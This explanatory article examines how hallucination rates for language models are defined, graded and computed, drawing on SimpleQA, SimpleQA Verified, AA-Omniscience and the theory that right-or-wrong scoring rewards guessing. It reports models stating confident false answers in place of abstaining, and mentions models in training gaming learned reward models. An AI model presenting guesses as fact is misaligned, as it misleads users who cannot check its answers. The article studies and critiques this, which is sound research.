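# Measuring hallucination and factual error in language models tuned with human feedback

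## What is counted as a hallucination, and how a rate is produced

Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. People use these chatbots to look up things such as dates, medicines and court cases. Some of the answers are false but read just like the true ones, and researchers call these errors hallucinations. Developers often publish a hallucination rate for a new model, and it is commonly lower than the previous model's rate. The meaning of that rate depends on the definition of hallucination, how the developer trained the model, and several choices by whoever ran the test.

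### Correct about the world, faithful to a text

A hallucination is a specific statement by a model that is false or invented but presented as fact. Examples include a wrong birthday given without any sign of doubt and a reference to a book that nobody wrote. Vague answers and short stories that the user asked for don't count. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the word in nearly the same sense. They asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" and got three different wrong expansions. None of the chatbots abstained, which means declining to answer or saying that the model does not know.

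Other researchers define hallucination differently. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) observe that the field has no single working definition. They count any unqualified statement that a human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified, so a true statement can count if it lacks an adequate source. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark (a standard test) for hallucination, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compare a model's output with its training data and the user's prompt. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo, although Paris has since held the Games. They do not call this false answer a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data, but it is one under the definition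 at the head of this section.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the grader compares an answer with. Factual correctness is an answer's agreement with the world, which is what someone asking an open question wants. Faithfulness is an answer's agreement with a given text, such as a contract the user wants summarized or a reference answer, which is the answer a test's makers recorded as correct. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the word "hallucination" to failures of both kinds.

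Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn the distinction into two rules. Both work on claims, a claim being one checkable statement taken out of a longer answer. The faithfulness rule marks an answer as a hallucination if the reference fails to support even one of its claims. The correctness rule marks it only if a claim contradicts the reference, or is specific, checkable and false. Their guide for annotators uses the question "What is the capital of France?", with "Paris" as the reference. Applied to five possible answers, the rules give these verdicts:

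| Answer | Correctness rule | Faithfulness rule |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | no hallucination | no hallucination |
| Lyon | hallucination | hallucination |
| Paris, on the Seine | no hallucination | hallucination, because the reference does not mention a river |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | hallucination | hallucination |
| I am not sure | no hallucination | no hallucination |

The rules differ only in how they label the true answer with an added detail. This case is common because chatbots often add details, and Valjakka and colleagues found that the two kinds of label differed widely in an audit of 900 answers.

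### Where training rewards or punishes an error

Developers train a model in stages, each with its own measure of success. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes the result as a predictor and not yet an assistant, since it may continue a quiz question with more quiz questions. Pretraining rewards the model for giving a high probability to the token that came next in the text. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the text is true, so the model can learn falsehoods from it.

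Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will make errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from patterns if it has not seen them. The model has learned that a date follows the words "was born on", but for any given person 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The error rate depends on how many such facts are missing from the text, which can be estimated from the share that appear exactly once. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. The hallucination rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear once, so if 20% of birthday facts do, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong. This lower bound has small correction terms and applies to models whose probabilities are well matched to the text. It gives no meaningful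 minimum for facts such as national capitals, which training text repeats many times.

Next, developers train the model to imitate good answers to example instructions. This can teach the model to say "I don't know", if the examples do. It can also teach the model to state things it has no basis for, because an example answer may contain a fact that wasn't in the pretraining data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite an experiment in which training on new facts at first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

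The remaining stages use reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes answers with a high reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the reward comes from human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists this "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's paid crowd workers. Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents this sequence of example answers, reward model and reinforcement learning as the standard recipe.

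People may have little direct involvement in tuning a model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, took only the prompts from a dataset of human preferences and used a publicly available reward model to produce every reward. It excluded prompts with complex instructions from this stage because the reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer had followed them.

RLHF penalizes a factual error when the rater notices it. A rater who does not know the fact and does not look it up may well prefer a fluent false answer to a hesitant true one, and the reward model will learn that preference. A rater may also find "I don't know" unhelpful even when it is the only honest reply, so RLHF may discourage abstention.

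Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers replaces the reward model with a program. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with a stored one, and for a coding task, it runs the code. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says the change was made because a model in training can game a learned reward model. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, learn to do so through reinforcement learning, though that statement does not specify the rewards. An automatic check scores only the final answer, so a false remark along the way is not penalized if that answer is right. If "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, guessing can raise the score but never lower it, and Kalai and colleagues give this as the main reason that hallucinations persist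 in finished models.

### From a list of questions to a percentage

Whoever publishes a hallucination rate has chosen questions, prompted a model with them, graded the answers and divided one count by another.

A model's hallucination rate depends on the choice of questions. For their short-answer test, Bang and colleagues started from 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia articles. They sorted the articles into ten difficulty bands by how central each page is, a proxy for how often its content appears in training data, and drew 500 from each band. A language model then wrote one question and one short answer per page. The team generates new questions for each evaluation so that developers cannot train on them in advance. In another task, they ask about things that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. The model should abstain, because any description would be made up. A model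 can have very different rates on the two tasks, and neither may be close to its rate on everyday questions. Some of the stored answers are also wrong; when Bang and colleagues checked a sample, 97.2% were correct.

When prompting a model, testers make at least two decisions that a headline hallucination rate tends to leave out. One is whether the model can search the web. If it can, the test measures the model and the search tool together, rather than what the model retained from training. Another is whether the model may abstain. Kalai and colleagues (2025) allowed abstention by asking for a birthday with the instruction to respond only "if you know", whereas a prompt that asks for a best guess rules it out.

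Then a grader, the person or program that decides whether an answer is correct, goes through the responses. The simplest program looks for an exact match with the reference. It will reject "USA" where the reference has "United States", so *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that a failed match does not by itself establish a hallucination. Most large tests now use another language model as the grader. In *HalluLens*, the grading model first decides whether the response abstains. If not, it compares the response with the stored answer and labels it correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Bang and colleagues count the last two as hallucinations. By their own check, the grader was right about correctness in 95.56% of cases. Even with accuracy this high, the grader's errors could move a rate by about four points if they all ran in one direction. They may do so because, as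 Kalai and colleagues note, a grading model can accept a wrong answer from a model that bluffs well.

For a short answer there are four possible outcomes:

- Correct: the answer agrees with the reference or with the facts, depending on the rule.
- Partly correct: for example, the question asks for two founders of a company and the answer gets one of them right.
- Incorrect: the answer is wrong.
- Not attempted: the model abstains.

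Many tests use fewer categories. Kalai and colleagues (2026) use correct, incorrect and abstain. Valjakka and colleagues labelled each answer as either a hallucination or not, and acknowledge that such a label cannot record partial correctness. When a test has no middle category, someone has to decide which of the other categories partly correct answers belong in.

A long answer may contain thirty claims of which one is false, so it makes little sense to grade the whole answer as right or wrong. Graders therefore split the text into claims and check each one. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are wrong, and the response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. If ten responses each contain twenty claims, exactly one of which is false, the claim-level rate is 5% and the response-level rate is 100%.

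The last step in producing a hallucination rate is to divide the number of wrong outputs by a chosen denominator. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and gives 50 correct answers, 5 partly correct and 25 incorrect, and abstains on the other 20. The incorrect answers are 25% of all questions, 31% of the 80 questions the model attempted (the kind of denominator Bang and colleagues use), and 50% of the questions it failed to answer fully correctly. All three figures are accurate, but a reader who sees only one cannot work out the others.

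These counts leave out how confident the model was in its answers. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise at every other level. For a language model, testers can take the confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers, or ask it for a percentage. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still almost always wrong, as when it gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday and then names one. Good calibration does, however, provide a basis for deciding which questions the model should abstain from answering.

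### What a fall in the rate can mean

Suppose the developer of the model above releases a successor, and the share of incorrect answers on the same 100 questions drops from 25% to 15%. The successor may know more and correctly answer ten questions that the earlier model got wrong. It may instead abstain on those ten. Or it may be no better, and the grader now marks ten wrong answers as correct.

| | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Incorrect, of all questions | Incorrect, of attempted questions |
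|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 25% | 31% |
| New model knows more | 60 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 15% | 19% |
| New model declines more often | 50 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 15% | 21% |
| Grader misses ten errors | 60 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 15% | 19% |

More frequent abstention is easy to detect if the developer publishes all four counts, because the number of unattempted questions rises. It may help users, since a person who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but Bang and colleagues point out that it adds nothing to the model's knowledge. It can also reduce the number of correct answers, when a model declines questions it would have got right.

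A lapse by the grader is harder to find. It can occur when the tester switches to a more lenient grading model, or when the new model being tested gives longer and more plausible wrong answers than the old one. The published counts are then identical to those for a gain in knowledge, as the second and fourth rows of the table show. To tell the two apart, someone has to recheck the answers by a better method.

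## SimpleQA and the reward for guessing

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 to test how well language models recall facts. It has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Results on SimpleQA show how much a hallucination rate can depend on a model's tendency to guess. Kalai and colleagues used these results in 2025 to argue that ordinary scoring encourages hallucination.

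### How OpenAI built the test

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, limited SimpleQA to questions with a single short answer because a long response can contain dozens of claims that are hard to check. Human annotators wrote each question together with an answer and a link to a supporting web page. The answer had to be the only correct one and stay correct over time. For example, an annotator could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first annotator's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites.

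The trainer also looked at four responses to each question from OpenAI models, which for most of the project were all versions of GPT-4, and wrote a new question if none of them was incorrect. A score of 40% on SimpleQA therefore does not mean that a model gets 60% of everyday questions wrong. Anthropic's Claude models were not used to select questions but also scored below 50%, so the questions were not hard only for OpenAI's models.

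A version of ChatGPT grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted by comparing it with the reference answer. A response that names the right footballer and adds a wrong one is graded incorrect, even if it hedges with "but I am not totally sure". There is no grade for partly correct answers. If the question asks for the names of Obama's two children, "Malia" alone is incorrect, but a response that gives Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other name counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades.

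To estimate how many questions were faulty, the researchers had a third trainer answer a random 1,000. The grader marked 56 of these answers as wrong. Of those, 15 were the grader's errors and 13 were the trainer's. The other 28 came from faults in the test. For example, reputable sources give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. This puts the rate of faulty questions at about 3%, provided that the grader did not wrongly accept any of the other 944 answers.

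OpenAI combined the three grades into one number, the F-score. It is the harmonic mean (an average that is pulled towards the lower value) of the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of attempted questions that it got right. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* questions not attempted, the formula is

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

Two models with similar F-scores can differ greatly in how often they are wrong. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4, got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and abstained on 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F-score of 35.0, got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and abstained on 35.0%.

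The F-score also rewards guessing. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator whether the answer is right or wrong, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is right. Wei and colleagues point out that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected score. A less likely guess also raises it if its chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F-score, so for a model with an F-score of 40%, any chance above 20% is enough. Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai, lead author on the 2025 paper, with noticing the problem, and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead.

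The SimpleQA paper also tests whether a model's confidence in its answers matches their accuracy. The confidence percentages that models stated were consistently higher than their accuracy. When models answered each question 100 times, the answers they repeated most often were more likely to be correct, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy.

Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared short and long answers from 16 models and found that they systematically disagreed. A model may give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong when writing his biography.

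### What SimpleQA Verified changed

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), by Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google, reduced the test to 1,000 questions. The original was repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The team removed questions that shared a source page or closely resembled one another, which left 2,664. They dropped another 809 because the publishers of the source pages had restricted how AI developers could use their sites. They then thinned out overrepresented topics and kinds of answer (a third of the original answers were dates), and removed 145 questions with ambiguous or conflicting answers. Finally, they tried the remaining questions on leading models and discarded 73 that all of them could answer.

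Correcting faulty questions made the test easier, but keeping the hardest questions made it harder, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F-score of 55.1 on the original version and 55.6 on the new one.

Haas and colleagues also changed the instructions to the grader. The original grader required numbers to match the reference to the last significant figure. The new reference answers include an acceptable range, so for a count of 8,282 United Nations volunteers, anything from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct. On the same 1,073 questions, this change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4. The new instructions also affect the error rate directly, because they count a response that lists several possible answers without choosing one as not attempted, while the original instructions count it as incorrect.

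The team tested 13 models in 2025, all without web search. These are the results for five of them, with the share of incorrect answers worked out from the published figures:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct, of attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.9% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 53.8% | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% | 28.3 |
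| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 24.6 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.8% | 23.4 |

Claude Opus 4 gave the fewest wrong answers of all 13 models, and when it did answer, it was right about as often as GPT-5. It ranked seventh because it abstained on nearly two thirds of the questions. Models with search and other tools get almost everything right, so the test is useful only for measuring what a model can recall unaided.

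All of these models now have successors, whose scores depend heavily on whether the tester discourages abstention. Epoch AI, a research organization, runs the test itself and reports some refusal rates on its *SimpleQA Verified* page. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction not to abstain and retired the scores it had measured without one. Its current scores are a better measure of models' factual knowledge, but they no longer show how often a model would guess when free to abstain, and they cannot be compared with those from 2025.

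### Similar accuracy, a third of the errors

In OpenAI's announcement of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small models on the original SimpleQA:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Incorrect | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, would rank slightly ahead on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model's error rate is lower because it abstained on about half the questions, not because it answered more of them correctly.

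The newer model must have been fairly good at identifying the questions it would get wrong, because it abstained on about half the questions and still answered 22% correctly. If o4-mini had declined half the questions at random, it would have answered only about 12% correctly. Even so, 54% of the answers the newer model gave were wrong, against 76% for o4-mini. The hallucination rate therefore fell by less than a third as a share of answers given, but by almost two thirds as a share of all questions.

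### From classifying statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces errors. They show that a model that generates only valid statements could also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so a model must make errors when it generates text where that classification is hard.

Take all the plausible statements that a model might produce, and divide them into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Now set a test for a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. A language model can serve as the classifier if one labels a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors in the set. The result is

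err ≥ 2 · err<sub>class</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err<sub>class</sub> is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the cutoff and the total probability of those statements in the training text.

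The proof follows from the two ways the classifier can fail. If it accepts an error, that error has a probability above the cutoff of 1/|*E*|, so the share of errors accepted cannot exceed the probability that the model generates an accepted error. If it rejects a valid statement, that statement's probability is at or below the cutoff. The model and the training text give the statements in this low-probability group the same total probability, apart from a difference of δ. Valid statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's total, and the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half the test. If the classifier does no better than a coin toss, err<sub>class</sub> is one half, and nearly everything the model generates on that subject will be wrong.

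The inequality assumes that the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with real text. The inequality is informative only if wrong statements greatly outnumber valid ones and δ is small. They argue that pretraining keeps δ small because, if the model's probabilities above the cutoff were too high or too low overall, scaling them all by one factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such simple improvements. A version for questions and answers counts "I don't know" as valid, so a birthday question has two valid responses and 364 wrong ones, which makes the correction about half a percentage point.

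Birthdays are the clearest case of a subject on which no classifier can do well. The lower bound for such facts, the share seen only once in training, builds on a method of Alan Turing's for estimating the chance that the next item in a sample will be new. If *s* is that share among *N* training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions. With 100 million examples, 20% of them seen once, the bound is about 18% for a model with no miscalibration. With only 10,000 examples the third term alone is about 90 percentage points, and the bound is useless. The theorem also assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated to one another.

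An earlier bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, did not cover questions or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of this bound gives no information when the training text is too large relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it, unless a further assumption is made about probabilities. The 2025 theorem has a correction term that shrinks as the training text grows.

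A classifier can also fail when there is a pattern to learn but the model is too weak to learn it. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted one D. A better model can avoid such errors.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guesses

A finished chatbot could avoid these errors by abstaining, but right-or-wrong scoring doesn't reward abstention. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while an abstention always scores 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of scoring.

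They propose deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the tester chooses. A correct answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The term *pt* cancels from both sides, which leaves *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. For three thresholds and three levels of confidence, the expected scores are:

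| Threshold *t* | Penalty | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Some school exams have penalized wrong answers for years, and AA-Omniscience, another short-answer test, also deducts points for errors. Kalai and colleagues add that testers should state the threshold in the prompt, because the right amount of caution depends on the penalty, and a model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been given. They also argue that testers should build the penalty into the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, including programming tests.

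With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the SimpleQA figures above come to −51 points per 100 questions for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0, higher than either model. But neither model was told of a penalty, so these totals do not show how the models would have behaved if they had been.

### Would different scoring be enough?

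Kalai and colleagues reject some critics' view that hallucination is inevitable, noting that their theorem applies only to pretrained models. A program that answered questions from a stored list and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of language. They also disagree with those who expect hallucination to disappear as models become more accurate, because some real questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. Even with web search, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

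It is less certain that scoring is the main reason finished models guess. The 2025 paper supports this claim with a proof about the best strategy and a survey of benchmarks, but it does not report an experiment that trains the same model under both kinds of scoring. OpenAI's comparison suggests that a developer can make a model abstain much more while the old benchmarks remain in use, with a loss of two points of accuracy. There are also good reasons to keep some tests that discourage abstention. Epoch AI now discourages it on SimpleQA Verified because refusal rates varied so widely between models.

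The proposal also depends on models adjusting their behaviour to a stated threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that abstention rose with the threshold in the instructions, although the model's own confidence was the strongest predictor of abstention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, summarizes other tests with mixed results. In one, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. In a case study from the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had declined every question.

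Moon's own experiment separates the effect of the threshold from that of the surrounding words. It tested twelve versions of four small open models using the scoring rule from the 2026 paper, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The scale is different, but the best policy is still to answer only above confidence *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. A stricter threshold should never lead to more answers, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

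In four other models, which abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions, the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points, so abstention already being near its maximum with the added line may not fully explain the small increase. The models may also have been unable to judge their own chances of being correct, so Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. The result may not apply to the leading models, which are much stronger than these. But it does show that a high abstention rate under a stated threshold is poor evidence that a model is applying the threshold.

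Moon had more success with a separate program that decided whether to release the model's answer. The program asked the model whether its own answer was true, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, it released answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were correct. The conversion did not transfer reliably to new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 0.75, the program did worse than always abstaining.

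Kalai and colleagues want developers to train and select future models under the new scoring, so poor compliance by existing models does not refute them. Moon tried such training on a small scale, using example decisions for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Afterwards, OLMo 3 7B answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but at least 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model answer less often as the threshold rose, but the same added sentence again undid the abstention. The two-threshold training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, that model scored worse before training than it would have by never answering, and better afterwards.

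## AA-Omniscience and the choice of denominator

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Like SimpleQA, it consists of short factual questions that models answer from memory, but it deducts points for wrong answers. The firm also publishes a hallucination rate with an unusual denominator. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined to answer, rather than by all questions or all answers given. A leading model can have a rate of about 69% while getting only 22% of all questions wrong.

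### How the firm builds and runs the test

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the questions, using official documentation and other authoritative sources. Its draft question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had several correct answers, so it narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about the date of the latest change to the Python 3.13 documentation because the answer depended on one particular source.

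Machine-written questions are easy to add and update. But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's phrasing may favour related models, and, unlike OpenAI with SimpleQA, they do not estimate how many questions are faulty. They also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure that the test was hard, so the error rates, like SimpleQA's, do not apply to everyday questions.

The models have no web search or other tools. Artificial Analysis tells them to give only the answer, and adds that admitting they don't know is better than answering wrongly. Kalai and colleagues recommend also telling models how large the penalty for a wrong answer is, which Artificial Analysis does not do.

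Another language model then grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. "24.8" counts as correct, "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain as not attempted. If the model says it doesn't know the answer and then suggests two possible names, the response also counts as not attempted, so a model can hedge without a penalty.

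The line between correct and partly correct is less clear. Under the grader's instructions, "100.2 million" is correct if the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partly correct if the reference is "28", because it gives more detail than the question requires. Two graders could reasonably classify such answers differently and so get different hallucination rates, even if they agree on every wrong answer.

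### Three figures from four grades

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* partly correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions. Artificial Analysis calculates three figures from them:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 · (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, which the firm originally named the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct one adds, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but gave more wrong answers than Claude Opus 4.1.

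The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer fully correctly. The denominator therefore includes abstentions and partly correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### Two models under three denominators

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page in November 2026. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions. That is about 69% of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

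Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These two figures are enough to recover the others. If *C* is its accuracy as a fraction, its wrong answers are 0.11 × (1 − *C*) of all questions, so

*C* − 0.11 × (1 − *C*) = 0.54.

This gives an accuracy of about 59%, with wrong answers to about 5% of the questions. The table shows the results for both models. The share of answers given excludes partly correct answers, whose number the page does not list.

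| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 68% | 59% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 22% | 5% |
| Wrong, of answers given | 24% | 7% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 69% | 11% |

Carbon does better under all three denominators, but its advantage ranges from 17 to 58 percentage points. The most useful figure depends on what the user does with the answers.

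Someone who cannot check an answer should look at the share of given answers that are wrong. On questions like these, about one in four of Fable 5.1's answers would be wrong, against one in fourteen of Carbon's. A company that puts 10,000 such questions to a model and stores the answers should look at wrong answers as a share of all questions, because that determines how many false entries its records will contain. It could expect about 2,200 from Fable 5.1 and fewer than 500 from Carbon.

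Artificial Analysis's own rate is most useful to an engineer whose system searches the web whenever the model says it does not know. If the model gives a wrong answer, the system does not search. With Fable 5.1, this would happen on 69% of the questions where a search was needed. Jackson and colleagues suggest models with low rates for this kind of system, even if those models know less.

A researcher who will check every answer anyway loses only some time to a wrong one, so Fable 5.1's higher accuracy may matter more. The best model also depends on the field. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and the sciences.

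The same arithmetic can expose mistakes in published figures. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 4.1 with a hallucination rate of 0%, which was probably an error on the page. The model's accuracy at launch was 36% and its net score was 4.8, so it must have answered about 31% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 49%.

### What a low rate leaves out

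A model with a low hallucination rate may still be wrong in most of the answers it gives. At launch, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 26%, against 81% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Its wrong answers were 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of all questions, so it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 correct ones. GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers for every 39 correct ones. Excluding partly correct answers, Haiku was wrong in 58% of the answers it gave and GPT-5 in 56%. Haiku gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, but a user had no more reason to trust an answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5.

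MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in September 2026, at 1%. It has about one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy generally rises with size among models whose parameters are public, so this model probably knows few of the answers. A model with no knowledge can reach a rate of 1% by abstaining on nearly every question.

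The net score has a similar weakness. A program that always abstained would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models at launch. No real model came close to this, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0. But this would also encourage more guessing, because a guess would raise the expected score if it had more than a 33% chance of being right, instead of more than 50%.

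A model can also lower its hallucination rate by answering less precisely. Partly correct answers count in the denominator but not in the numerator, so a rounded answer such as "25" gives a lower rate than a wrong figure with one decimal place. Rounding reduces accuracy only if the model would have got the precise figure right.

Comparisons between models are also difficult because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. When a model learns the answer to a question on which it used to abstain, its number of wrong answers stays the same, but the denominator shrinks, so the rate goes up.

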